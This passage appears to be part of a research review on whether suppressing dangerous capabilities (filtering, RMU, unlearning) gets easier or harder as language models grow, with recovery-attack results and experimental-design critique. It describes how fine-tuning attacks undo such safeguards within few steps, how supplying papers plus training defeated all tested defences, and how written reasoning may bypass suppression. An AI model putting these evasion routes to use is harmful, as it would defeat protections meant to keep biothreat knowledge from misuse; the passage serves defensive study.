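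Testing one setting per size is weak evidence for a trend, since that setting might happen to suit larger models. Glarou and Jaggi therefore varied the intervention strength at the three smaller sizes. Increasing the strength raised the recovery cost at first, then mostly damaged the rest of the model. For the same increase in general loss, larger models could reach a higher recovery cost, and the highest recovery cost they reached also rose with size. This is better evidence than the table because it compares a range of strengths at each size. But Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

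They also found that the loss before an attack can be misleading. Optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, keep a running record of past gradients. In a 224-million-parameter model, sharing one record between ordinary training and suppression tripled the increase in medical loss compared with using separate records. But nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of the attack, and the capability was easier to recover. The shared record also did far more damage to the model's performance on biology.

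In absolute terms, all of these defences took little training to break. The largest model needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss, which is about fifty training steps and 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining. When filtering was the only defence, two or three steps were enough.

### When to start suppressing

If suppression works best during pretraining, a developer has to decide when to begin it. Glarou and Jaggi compared models that began suppression at the start of pretraining with models that began 60% of the way through. Both groups took the same number of suppression steps, so the models that began late took them more often. They adjusted the strength of suppression until the two groups had roughly the same general loss.

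Starting late made the capability harder to recover than starting early at every model size. Relative to filtering alone, the difficulty of recovery was 3.05 with an early start and 3.67 with a late one at 113 million parameters, 4.07 and 6.78 at 224 million, and 13.53 and 16.01 at 521 million. More frequent steps don't explain the difference, because using the late runs' shorter interval from the beginning of training gave only 2.77 in the smallest model.

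Starting early, however, did less damage on biology questions, and the gap between the early and later starts grew from 0.17 to 0.32 across the three model sizes. The early start did slightly more damage to general knowledge in the smallest model but slightly less in the other two. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that selective suppression can start earlier in training in larger models.

One tentative explanation is that, early in pretraining, a model may use the same internal features to predict medical text and everything else. Gradient ascent on medical documents then damages features the model also uses for other text. Later, the model develops features more specific to medicine, which suppression can target. If larger models reach that stage sooner, suppression can work when started earlier in them than in smaller models.

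That explanation is plausible, but Glarou and Jaggi did not look inside the models to check it, and the recovery costs support it only weakly. The recovery cost for an early start was 83% of that for a late start at 113 million parameters, 60% at 224 million and 85% at 521 million. This share falls and then rises, and nobody ran the comparison at 1.03 billion. The biology results are better evidence for the explanation because they move steadily in the expected direction.

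### Filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on larger models and on biothreat knowledge, a subject closer to the real concern. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from biothreat-related papers, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A second version used a classifier to restore some of the harmless documents in the last stage of training. Running this version took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

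The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, where guessing would score about 25%. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and they showed no clear loss of general ability.

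The recovery tests ran for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted recovery more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it reads harmful material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

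This shows that filtering can still work at nearly four times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest model. But O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size, so their results can't show whether filtering's effect gets stronger or weaker with scale, and they leave scaling trends to future work.

Filtering lasted two or three steps in Glarou and Jaggi's 1.03-billion-parameter model and withstood up to 10,000 in O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model, but most of that difference probably comes from the tests rather than from scale. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's, and their filter had raised that loss by only 0.21. A model can close some of that gap just by getting used to how medical papers are written. At Glarou and Jaggi's three smaller model sizes, filtered models that reached the target were no better at medical questions than before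 the attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models could answer questions, which takes much more relearning.

### From these sizes to frontier models

Companies train their strongest models with many thousands of times more compute than Rathi and Radford used for their largest model. Rathi and Radford's series covers a range of about 900-fold, so applying the trend to a frontier model means extending it much further than anyone has measured. The trend is a straight line over the measured range, which is encouraging, but it could still bend at larger scales.

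Rathi and Radford worry that larger models might learn from the few examples a filter misses. Suppression could therefore improve with size until models are able to learn from those examples, and then get worse, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. They ask for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. The medical results show no sign of such a reversal, but all the models in the series may be too weak to show it.

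Good labels may also be harder to get. Rathi and Radford relied partly on Claude Sonnet 4, a model far more capable than any they trained. Glarou and Jaggi used a model with 30 billion parameters to label data for models with at most 1.03 billion. A company building the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. Recognising a dangerous passage is easier than acting on it, so a weaker labeller may be good enough, but nobody has established how much weaker it can be. The labeller's accuracy matters because even small error rates sharply reduced the slowdown.

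A filtered model may still be able to use information it looks up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biothreat-related papers and gave the models each paper's abstract along with the question. The filtered models answered well, even though filtering had removed their own knowledge of the subject. Circuit breaking prevented this, but an attacker who combined the abstracts with further training defeated every defence the researchers tried. Matching a large filtered model to a tiny unfiltered one by medical loss is misleading when models can look things up, because a 22-million-parameter model would get little from a virology paper, while a large filtered model might follow it well and explain it to someone else. A frontier model would presumably do better still, particularly if it can search the web.

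O'Brien and colleagues also added false biothreat documents to the last stage of training, because other researchers had changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about biology to guess better. Success in the earlier work did not predict this result, but model size may not be the reason, because the documents and tests also differed.

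The largest models in these experiments also had at most brief training in answering questions or chatting. Frontier developers add long training in reasoning and tool use before releasing a product, and this could rebuild skills that filtering had kept out. A fairly inexpensive test would be to give filtered models of several sizes the same reasoning training and measure how much ability in the target domain they regain.

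### From medical facts to general skills

Medicine suits filtering well because much of it consists of specific facts, such as which drug treats which infection, that a model can't work out for itself. It also has a distinctive vocabulary that a classifier can spot. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge of this kind because it is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast it with tendencies such as toxic language, which requires no specialised knowledge. Other researchers had found that filtering for such tendencies sometimes left models less robust to attack.

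Offensive cyber skill lies in between. Breaking into a system requires some specialised facts, but it also depends on programming, debugging and patient problem-solving, which no developer wants to remove. Suppose that a filter removes every document about hacking, but that models learn most of the skill from ordinary programming text. The filtered models' loss on hacking material would then fall almost as fast with compute as the unfiltered models' loss. In the slowdown formula, β would be close to α, so the slowdown would barely grow with model size. The slowdown rose for medicine because larger unfiltered models kept gaining from medical text that the filtered models never saw.

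The medical trend may not apply to other subjects, so both exponents need to be measured for each one. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for text containing medical knowledge, while some text may improve a capability without containing any. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unresolved whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, and how this changes with scale. Even measuring the exponents might not settle whether the trend applies, because a model's loss on hacking text can fall smoothly while its success rate at a complete attack stays near zero, then rises quickly once it can carry out every step.

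Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would be useful even then. A model that never learned a dangerous subject would have to reason through it at length, and the written reasoning would give a company's monitoring systems more to detect. This helps only when the company runs the model itself, because someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the monitoring.

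## How the choice of measure can change or reverse the comparison

Researchers who think capabilities are harder to suppress in larger models usually cite what those models can still do after treatment, while those who think suppression gets stronger with scale usually cite how far a treated model falls behind an untreated one, or how much training it takes to restore the capability. Both groups can be right about the same models, because these measures can move in opposite directions as models grow.

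### Scores near chance

Suppose a test offers four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows invented results for a small and a large model.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 28% → 25% | 75% → 40% |
| Points lost | 3 | 35 |
| Share of above-chance score lost | 100% | 70% |
| Points left above chance | 0 | 15 |

The large model lost almost twelve times as many points. But the small model lost everything it could do beyond guessing, and the large model didn't. The share in the third row is

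share lost = (before − after) / (before − chance)

which gives 3/3 for the small model and 35/50 for the large one. Someone worried about misuse should care most about the last row, where the large model comes out worse despite its bigger drop.

The small model's 100% is also very uncertain. On a test of 1,000 questions, the difference between two scores near 25% has a standard error of about two points, so the true drop could easily be zero or six points, and the share lost could be almost anything. For the large model, the same error puts the share lost between about 64% and 76%. The small model had so little of the capability to begin with that its result can't show whether the method works.

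The WMDP comparison changes when each drop is divided by the model's original above-chance score. Li and colleagues' method lowered Yi-34B's biosecurity score by 9.2 points more than Zephyr-7B's, but Yi-34B lost 88% of its above-chance score and Zephyr-7B lost 89%. The whole difference in points therefore came from Yi-34B's higher starting score. In cybersecurity, the two drops differed by only 1.4 points, but Yi-34B lost 80% of its above-chance score and Zephyr-7B lost all of it.

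A model without the relevant knowledge can also score above chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, so a model that scores 50% may know very little biology. Researchers can estimate this floor by testing a model that was never trained on the target domain.

A floor effect is also why Rathi and Radford gave medical exam questions only to their largest models. Performance depended on the training data as well as on size. In early experiments, even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the exams when trained on ordinary web pages, so they switched to educational ones.

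### Losses and multiples of compute

Loss is more useful for small models because it can change even when a model picks the wrong answer both before and after treatment. Glarou and Jaggi give the model a medical question without the answer choices and measure its loss on the text of the correct answer. But a given rise in loss doesn't mean the same thing at every size. If an untreated model's loss follows the power law a × C^(−α), and treatment raises the loss from L to L + Δ, then

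slowdown = (1 + Δ/L)^(1/α)

Suppose that α is 0.1 and the treatment adds 0.4 to the loss at every size. The slowdown is 2.6 for a small model with an untreated loss of 4, and 6.2 for a large model with an untreated loss of 2. The slowdown more than doubles even though the added loss is the same, because reducing the loss from 2.4 to 2 takes a larger multiple of compute than reducing it from 4.4 to 4.

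This may explain why two studies of document filtering seem to disagree. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown it causes grows with model size. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.39, 1.24, 1.37 and 1.27 from the smallest model to the largest, so the increase did not grow with size. The two results don't contradict each other, but the formula can't fully account for the contrast because the filters and test texts also differed.

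Methods can also rank differently by their loss before an attack than by the number of tokens an attacker needs to recover the capability. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, RMU left the medical loss about three times as high as token replacement did, yet an attacker needed 13 times fewer tokens to undo it. Glarou and Jaggi found that, at 521 million parameters, RMU raised the loss on medical questions by 5.10 and their suppression steps during pretraining raised it by 4.79, but undoing RMU took about a tenth as many tokens.

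### Dividing the recovery cost

Glarou and Jaggi report the training needed to recover the capability both as a number of tokens and as a multiple of the amount needed with document filtering alone. Rathi and Radford plot it as a share of pretraining compute. The table gives Glarou and Jaggi's token counts in millions, each followed in brackets by its percentage of the pretraining tokens. They state only the 0.010% for suppression steps in the largest model. The other percentages are calculated from their counts, using about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

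| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 (0.0058%) | 0.17 (0.0075%) | 0.39 (0.017%) |
| 224 million | 0.12 (0.0027%) | 0.17 (0.0038%) | 0.47 (0.010%) |
| 521 million | 0.12 (0.0012%) | 0.16 (0.0015%) | 1.58 (0.015%) |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 (0.0005%) | 0.15 (0.0007%) | 2.09 (0.010%) |

With suppression steps, the number of tokens rises more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the percentage falls by about 40%, though not steadily. The results for RMU are even more ambiguous. Its token count falls slightly and its percentage falls to a tenth. But its token count as a multiple of filtering's rises from 1.34 to 1.47, only because filtering becomes easier to undo.

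Multiples of such a small number are sensitive to small changes in it. One training step in the attack uses 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model recovered the capability in about two and a half steps. If it had needed half a step more, the suppression steps would have multiplied the number of tokens needed for recovery by 17 instead of 20.

The right unit depends on the decision it will inform. The token count matters to an attacker who has trouble finding text on the subject. Detailed text about weapons may be scarce, though medical papers are plentiful. An attacker who pays for computing time also has to consider the size of the model, since a larger model takes more compute to process each token. By the usual rule of thumb, undoing the suppression steps took about 49 times as much compute in the largest model as in the smallest, and even RMU took about eight times as much to undo.

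The percentage of pretraining is useful for comparing an attack with training a similar model from scratch. As it falls, downloading a suppressed model and retraining it saves more over training one from scratch. The multiple of filtering is useful to a developer who already filters and wants to know whether another safeguard is worth adding. Larger models may learn any new subject faster, and this measure helps correct for that because the filtered model is close to one never trained on medicine. In tests, Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed 99% of medical documents, although more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical.

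The starting model also affects the comparison. Rathi and Radford used RMU as an alternative to filtering and found RMU easier to undo than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models they had already filtered, so their multiples above 1 don't mean that RMU worked better than filtering.

### Unequal intervention strength

In RMU, a coefficient sets the length of the random vector used as the target for the activations. If the coefficient is 20, the target is twice the usual length in a model whose activations normally have a length of 10, but half the usual length in a model whose activations normally have a length of 40. Glarou and Jaggi point out that the same setting is therefore a different intervention in each model, so they set the length to five times the average activation length in each one. They also retuned the other settings at every size. From the smallest model to the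 largest, the weight on retained text fell from 125 to 1 and the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00015.

Rathi and Radford used the same RMU settings for all six model sizes, so part of the faster decline they found in RMU's resistance could come from settings that suited the small models better. In Glarou and Jaggi's retuned experiments, the training needed to recover the capability, as a share of pretraining, fell about tenfold for RMU and about twelvefold for filtering, so RMU didn't weaken faster than filtering. However, those models had both treatments, so the experiments don't fully separate their effects.

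Glarou and Jaggi also changed two settings at 1.03 billion parameters to keep general performance comparable. They reduced the learning rate for suppression steps from five times the ordinary rate to three times, and they raised the share of tokens that token filtering hides from 15% to 20%. Token filtering then did more damage to general text than before, while the suppression steps did less:

| Added general loss | 521 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
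|---|---|---|
| Token filtering | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Filtering with suppression steps | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The weaker learning rate probably reduced the number of tokens needed for recovery in the largest model, so the growth from 1.58 to 2.09 million tokens may understate the effect of size. The results for token filtering may instead overstate it. From 224 to 521 million parameters, recovery took about 1.5 times as much training after token filtering as after document filtering. The ratio then rose to 2.16, but the filter became stricter at the same point, so the rise could come from the filter, the size of the model, or both.

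The same suppression setting can produce different numbers of suppression steps in models of different sizes. Glarou and Jaggi used one suppression step for every 50 pretraining steps, but their larger models trained for longer, so the smallest model received about 140 suppression steps and the largest about 1,260. Compared with filtering alone, each suppression step increased the number of tokens needed to recover the capability by about 1,900 in the smallest model and 1,600 in the largest, where each step also used a lower learning rate. Whether the two models received the same treatment depends on whether treatment is measured by share of training or by number of steps.

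Unequal tuning can create an apparent trend with model size. If researchers try 50 settings on a small model and five on a large one, the capability will probably look easier to suppress in the small model, partly because the longer search found a better setting and partly because luck inflates the best of 50 noisy results more than the best of five. The bias reverses if they tune only the large model. Developers face the same problem when they copy a setting from a small test model to a large one, since a poor result may mean only that the setting needs adjusting.

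*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) shows how poor calibration can look like an effect of size. It adds a training term to the unlearning method SimNPO and tests it on Llama models. This raised the overall unlearning score by 0.050 at 1 billion parameters, 0.097 at 3 billion and 0.045 at 8 billion. The benefit nearly doubled and then fell by more than half, so a researcher who compared only two sizes could have concluded that it grows with size or that it shrinks. The paper attributes the peak to SimNPO having unlearned too little at 3 billion parameters, which left more room for improvement.

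### Matching the models

Using the same settings on two model sizes is the simplest way to compare them, but it can damage them by very different amounts. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) used gradient ascent to make models that read both images and text forget particular people. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 still scored 98% on questions about those people. The 13-billion-parameter version fell to 55%, but its score on people it was supposed to remember also fell, to 66%. The larger model was easier to suppress if only the forgotten people count, but it may have been damaged more overall. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion-parameter model kept less of the unwanted information than the 4-billion-parameter model, but it scored only 64% on retained people, compared with 94% for the smaller model.

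Researchers can instead match the models by damage to retained capabilities. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

mixed weights = (1 − m) × weights before + m × weights after

They choose the largest m that preserves nearly all of the model's original score on retained material, which lets them weaken an overly aggressive treatment without running it again. They then compare what remains of the target, measured by how much of an answer a model must see before it can complete the rest word for word. A model that needs the first quarter of the answer scores 0.75.

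Wang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. They compared Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, with Llama-2-7B, and concluded that smaller models are harder to unlearn. How strongly their scores for answers in the original wording support this conclusion depends on the measure. The larger model had the bigger drop in 17 of the 18 comparisons and lost the bigger share of its starting score in 15, but it ended with the lower score in only 10. It had memorised more to begin with, so its score could drop further and still end up higher than the smaller model's.

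The two models also lost different amounts of other knowledge. When 1% of the data was removed, Phi-1.5 kept at least 95% of its score on the retained data under every method, while Llama-2-7B kept between 89% and 91%. The larger model's greater loss may have made the target look easier to remove.

Another option is to treat every model until it reaches the same degree of suppression, and then compare the damage. MASC, Di Gennaro and colleagues' method that stops automatically, comes close to this. This comparison suits a developer who must meet a fixed safety limit and wants to know how much damage that would cause.

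Comparing whole trade-off curves avoids choosing one setting or one level of damage. Researchers apply the suppression method to each model at several strengths, then plot the damage to retained capabilities against the suppression achieved. If the large model's curve shows more suppression at every level of damage, the capability is easier to suppress in the large model by those two measures. If the curves cross, the comparison depends on how much damage the developer will accept. Glarou and Jaggi plotted such curves only for their three smaller model sizes.

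Curves still depend on how researchers measure the damage. An added general loss of 0.04 may take more compute to make up in a larger model, for the same reason that a fixed rise in medical loss can mean a larger slowdown. With α at 0.1, adding 0.04 is equivalent to losing about 11% of the training compute if the model's loss was 3.5, and about 15% if it was 2.5. A curve that favours the large model at equal added loss might favour it less at equal lost compute. The measured damage also depends on the baseline. At 521 million parameters, the suppression steps raised general loss by 0.04 compared with an unfiltered model, but by 0.06 compared with a filtered one, because filtering alone had slightly improved it.

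### Differences other than size

*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) also found unlearning less successful on a smaller model. It trained several models on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then unlearned one book. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, most measures separated the unlearned book from the retained ones. On Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, their scores often overlapped. However, Phi-3-mini has a different architecture, and using the same settings for every model may not have suited it.

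This looks like independent support for Wang and colleagues, but the small model in both studies belongs to Microsoft's Phi family. Microsoft trained those models largely on synthetic, textbook-style text and heavily filtered web pages, while most other developers rely more on ordinary web text. Neither study can rule out that Phi models of any size might be unusually resistant to unlearning. Zaradoukas and colleagues tested only one family, Qwen2.5, and reported the opposite trend, although they compared only the scores after unlearning.

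Training history can affect how easily a model unlearns, even when its size stays the same. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studies grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to handle new examples well, long after it has fitted its training examples. Within Phi-1.5, the examples the model had grokked were easier to unlearn with every method tested. Two models of different sizes may have reached different stages of grokking, especially if one trained for longer, and a difference caused by training would then look like an effect of size.

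The training algorithm can also change the result. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained some models with an optimiser called Muon and others with the more common AdamW. At 113 million parameters, a filtered model took 130,000 tokens to recover if it was trained with Muon and 270,000 with AdamW. This difference is larger than the one they found between their smallest and largest filtered Muon models. They let the attacker use the same optimiser as pretraining because a mismatch slows the attack, so a study that attacked every model with AdamW could make a Muon model look more resistant than it is.

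Differences in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can also distort the comparison. A large commercial model may refuse questions about weapons that a small research model answers. If researchers count refusals as wrong answers, the large model starts with a lower score, so the intervention appears to have less effect, even though refusing doesn't remove any knowledge. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving both models the same post-training or by testing both before post-training.

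A model's score also depends on elicitation, the work researchers do to bring out capabilities it already has. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on 122,000 examples from question-and-answer datasets, and accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind rose from 23% to 66%. The earlier score was about what guessing would give, but the models presumably already had much of the knowledge and needed practice with the format. If researchers put more effort into elicitation for a large model than for a small one, the large model will seem to have more capability to suppress. If they put more effort into the untreated models than the treated ones, suppression will look more effective than it is.

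### A design that isolates size

A fair experiment would use one family of models that share an architecture, tokenizer, optimiser and mix of training text. The sizes should span at least a hundredfold range, and the smallest untreated model should score clearly above the floor on the target test. If researchers add even smaller models and measure them by loss, they should also measure the larger ones by loss, so that one measure covers every size.

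Parameters and training data usually grow together, so researchers would need two series of models to separate their effects. Every model in the first series would train on the same number of tokens, while in the second the number of tokens would grow with the parameters. A trend that appears only in the second series probably comes from the extra training rather than the extra parameters.

Larger models also have more knowledge before suppression. To separate this from the effect of size, researchers could train some small models on extra target-domain text until they match a larger model's starting score. If suppression then affects both similarly, the difference between ordinary small and large models comes mainly from their knowledge. If the larger model still loses less, size itself makes suppression harder. The models would have to match on several kinds of question, since a small model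 might reach the same score with more memorised facts and less understanding.

Each treated model needs an untreated model of the same size for comparison. Recovery tests also need a model of that size that never saw the target domain. Researchers would tune the treatment with the same number of trials at every size, choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another. They would then plot the whole trade-off curve. They would tune the attacks just as carefully, because an attack developed on small models may fail on large ones for reasons unrelated to suppression.

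Researchers should report scores before and after treatment for both the target and the retained capabilities, so that readers can calculate the drop, the share lost and the residual capability. They should also report how many tokens and how much compute it takes to recover the target capability, and to teach it to the model never trained on it. Repeating pretraining with different random seeds would show how much of a trend might be due to chance. Since the largest models account for most of the expense, researchers could repeat the small runs many times and the largest two or three times, which would at least show whether the results vary more as models grow.

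## How larger models may hold the same capability differently

Even a fair comparison across sizes would show whether suppression gets easier or harder, but not why. Knowing why would help researchers judge whether a trend will continue in models larger than those they tested. A larger model might have more ways to reach the same answer. The capability might share more internal features with capabilities a developer wants to keep, or be more cleanly separated from them. The larger model might also compute the answer in different layers, or have larger activations, so that the same change to them has less effect. Researchers have demonstrated most of these differences inside individual models, but the link to size is mostly inferred.

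### The same outputs from different weights

Two models can behave alike and still hold different knowledge. In the imitation experiment described earlier, Lee and colleagues included a control that shows where the difference comes from. A teacher that had learned English but not Korean had two students of the same design, which copied its output probabilities on text in both languages. One student had already learned English and Korean, while the other started from random weights. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

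divergence = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

Here P is the teacher's probability for a token and Q is the student's. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are equal for every token, and it fell almost to zero for both students.

The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the teacher learned it, but the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the teacher. The pattern was the same when the models had to relearn multiplication and division. The students had the same design and teacher, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

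All these models were the same size, so the experiment can't show whether larger models keep more hidden knowledge. It does show that equal scores after suppression are weak evidence that a small model and a large one have lost the same amount of knowledge. A larger model could plausibly have more room to learn new behaviour without overwriting old knowledge, which would make unlearning harder in larger models. Testing this would require repeating the experiment at several sizes.

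### More than one route to an answer

If a model can reach an answer by several routes, an intervention has to block all of them. Suppose it has a 90% chance of blocking each route, independently of the others. It then fully suppresses a capability with one route 90% of the time, but a capability with three routes only 73% of the time. Real routes share components, so blocking one may block others. Still, if larger models have more routes, their capabilities should be harder to suppress. Krishnan and colleagues' results with invented biographies fit this prediction, because their larger models stopped answering questions but could still complete more of the biographies. They used gentler settings on those models, which may partly explain the result.

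*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, demonstrates that one model can hold the same information in separate forms. The researchers looked for directions in the activations that tend to make a model say a particular word, either immediately or later. At each layer, they averaged the effect of a small change in the activations over 1,000 prompts:

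J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Combining J with the model's usual conversion from activations to words gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers argue that they act as a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many separate processes can use.

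In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model read it. The model reported that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were much the same across eight passages. An intervention can therefore change a model's answers about a subject without changing its ability to use its knowledge of that subject.

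The researchers also suppressed the workspace as a whole. At each token, they removed the ten most active of these directions across a band of layers, sparing those for words the model was already likely to say next. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. Its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice general knowledge, judging sentiment or finding an answer in a given text, even with the widest band of layers treated. Its scores fell sharply on translation, summarising, writing sonnets and questions that require an unstated intermediate step. On these tasks, the treated model scored well below an untreated Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

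The paper describes this as a difference between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. The pattern is clearer than the categories. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the workspace, and they suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if it doesn't use it. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the workspace would then be true by definition. The tests that swapped a single concept are stronger evidence because the researchers had predicted which uses of the concept would change.

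Mathematics is an example of redundancy. Suppressing the workspace did much more damage when Sonnet 4.5 had to answer school maths problems directly than when it could write out its working. The researchers think the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations. Suppressing a skill could therefore succeed on a test that demands immediate answers but fail when the model can reason in writing. More capable models are generally better at long written reasoning, so this way around suppression probably becomes more important with scale.

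Whether a capability looks suppressed also depends on the test. Sonnet 4.5 kept its score on multiple-choice general knowledge questions but did much worse on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answer itself. Recognising a correct answer and recalling it can thus depend on different parts of the activations. Researchers who measure suppression only with multiple-choice questions, such as those in WMDP, could overlook either a large loss of ability or ability that remains.

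### Does the workspace change with size?

The researchers don't know how the workspace changes with model size, but they report a few comparisons. They asked the models questions that depend on an unstated concept, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapped that concept for another. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The set had 50 questions, so if each counted once, the gap between Haiku and the others is eight questions.

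An informal online post claims that a workspace depends on modern pretraining and not on parameter count, based on an experiment with two models from the GPT-2 family of 2019 and three from the Qwen3 family of 2025. Swapping intermediate concepts changed the answers of the Qwen3 models but never those of the GPT-2 models. This is decent evidence that a model doesn't need tens of billions of parameters to have something like a workspace. It doesn't show what in pretraining matters, since the two families differ in data, architecture and tokenizer. It also doesn't rule out an effect of size, because every model had less than 2 billion parameters and few questions were usable.

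The informal claim and the Claude results are compatible, since a workspace could appear in small models and still become more useful in large ones. If so, interfering with a large model's workspace might disrupt many uses of dangerous knowledge at once. But it would also disrupt reasoning that developers want to keep, as the ablation did in Sonnet 4.5.

### Shared features and finer separation

A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something, such as a country or a kind of virus. When the target domain and the retained capabilities use the same features, suppressing the domain damages those capabilities too. *Verbalizable Representations* demonstrates this kind of sharing. The researchers took prompts asking for France's capital, language or continent, and replaced the activation direction for "France" with the one for "China". The same replacement could change all the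 answers to match China. Such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength.

Directions are shared across languages too. When the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the character for "long". So an intervention aimed at an English concept can affect answers in other languages, which is useful for a developer who wants to remove a subject everywhere but a problem for one who needs to preserve related uses.

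If larger models reuse general features across more subjects, selective suppression should get harder with scale. A model might use the same features to debug code, find security flaws and exploit them, in which case no push could remove the ability to exploit flaws without affecting the other two. The swaps show that features can serve many purposes in one model, but not that larger models share features more.

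Larger models might instead separate related subjects more finely, which would make suppression easier. They usually have wider layers, with more numbers in each activation, so there are more directions available. The effect of overlap is easy to calculate. Removing one direction from the activations takes away a share of any other feature equal to

share removed = cos²(θ)

where θ is the angle between the two directions and the share refers to the feature's squared length. For two random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions, the average share is 0.1%, and with 10,000 dimensions it is 0.01%. Related features aren't random, though. If the angle between a vaccine feature and a weapons feature is 60 degrees, removing one takes away 25% of the other, however wide the model is. Extra width therefore helps only if training uses it to pull related features apart. Larger models may also represent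 more features, which would use up some of the extra room.

Some results across model sizes fit the idea that larger models separate features more finely. In Shilov and colleagues' tiny bilingual models, less of the missed Spanish leaked into the retained weights as the models grew. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, suppressing medicine did less damage to biology at larger sizes. The pair suggested that larger models tolerate early suppression because their features may separate sooner. But neither team measured the overlap between features, so these results support the mechanism only indirectly.

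Researchers also suppressed the workspace in Claude models while asking them to describe their stream of consciousness. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote coherently, but in a more detached, mechanical way. The smaller Haiku 4.5 lost coherence before its style changed. This could mean that Haiku's features overlap more, or that the suppression was stronger for Haiku, if ten directions carry a larger part of what a small model is doing.

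### Which layer, and how hard to push

The same capability may also depend on different layers in different models. *Verbalizable Representations* describes how Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate result 21 became the leading workspace content about 71% of the way through the model's layers, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, led only in the final layers. An intervention in one place might block one step without affecting the others.

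A layer chosen for an intervention in a small model can be the wrong one in a larger model. Layer 7 is 22% of the way through a model with 32 layers but only 9% of the way through one with 80. To intervene at the same relative depth, a developer would have to choose about layer 18, and even that may be wrong because the capability may not sit at the same relative depth in both models. If the developer copies the layer number, suppression should be weaker in the larger model, but searching for the best layer may fix this.

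The size of the activations matters as well, and RMU shows how. For each piece of text, RMU adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = ‖h(forget) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

In this formula, h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text, and double bars denote length. u is a random vector of length 1, so c sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight on retained text.

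*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, applying it separately at each layer from the third to the last. The target length for activations on target-domain text, c, was fixed at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, these activations started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length hardly changed, and the first term of the loss never settled.

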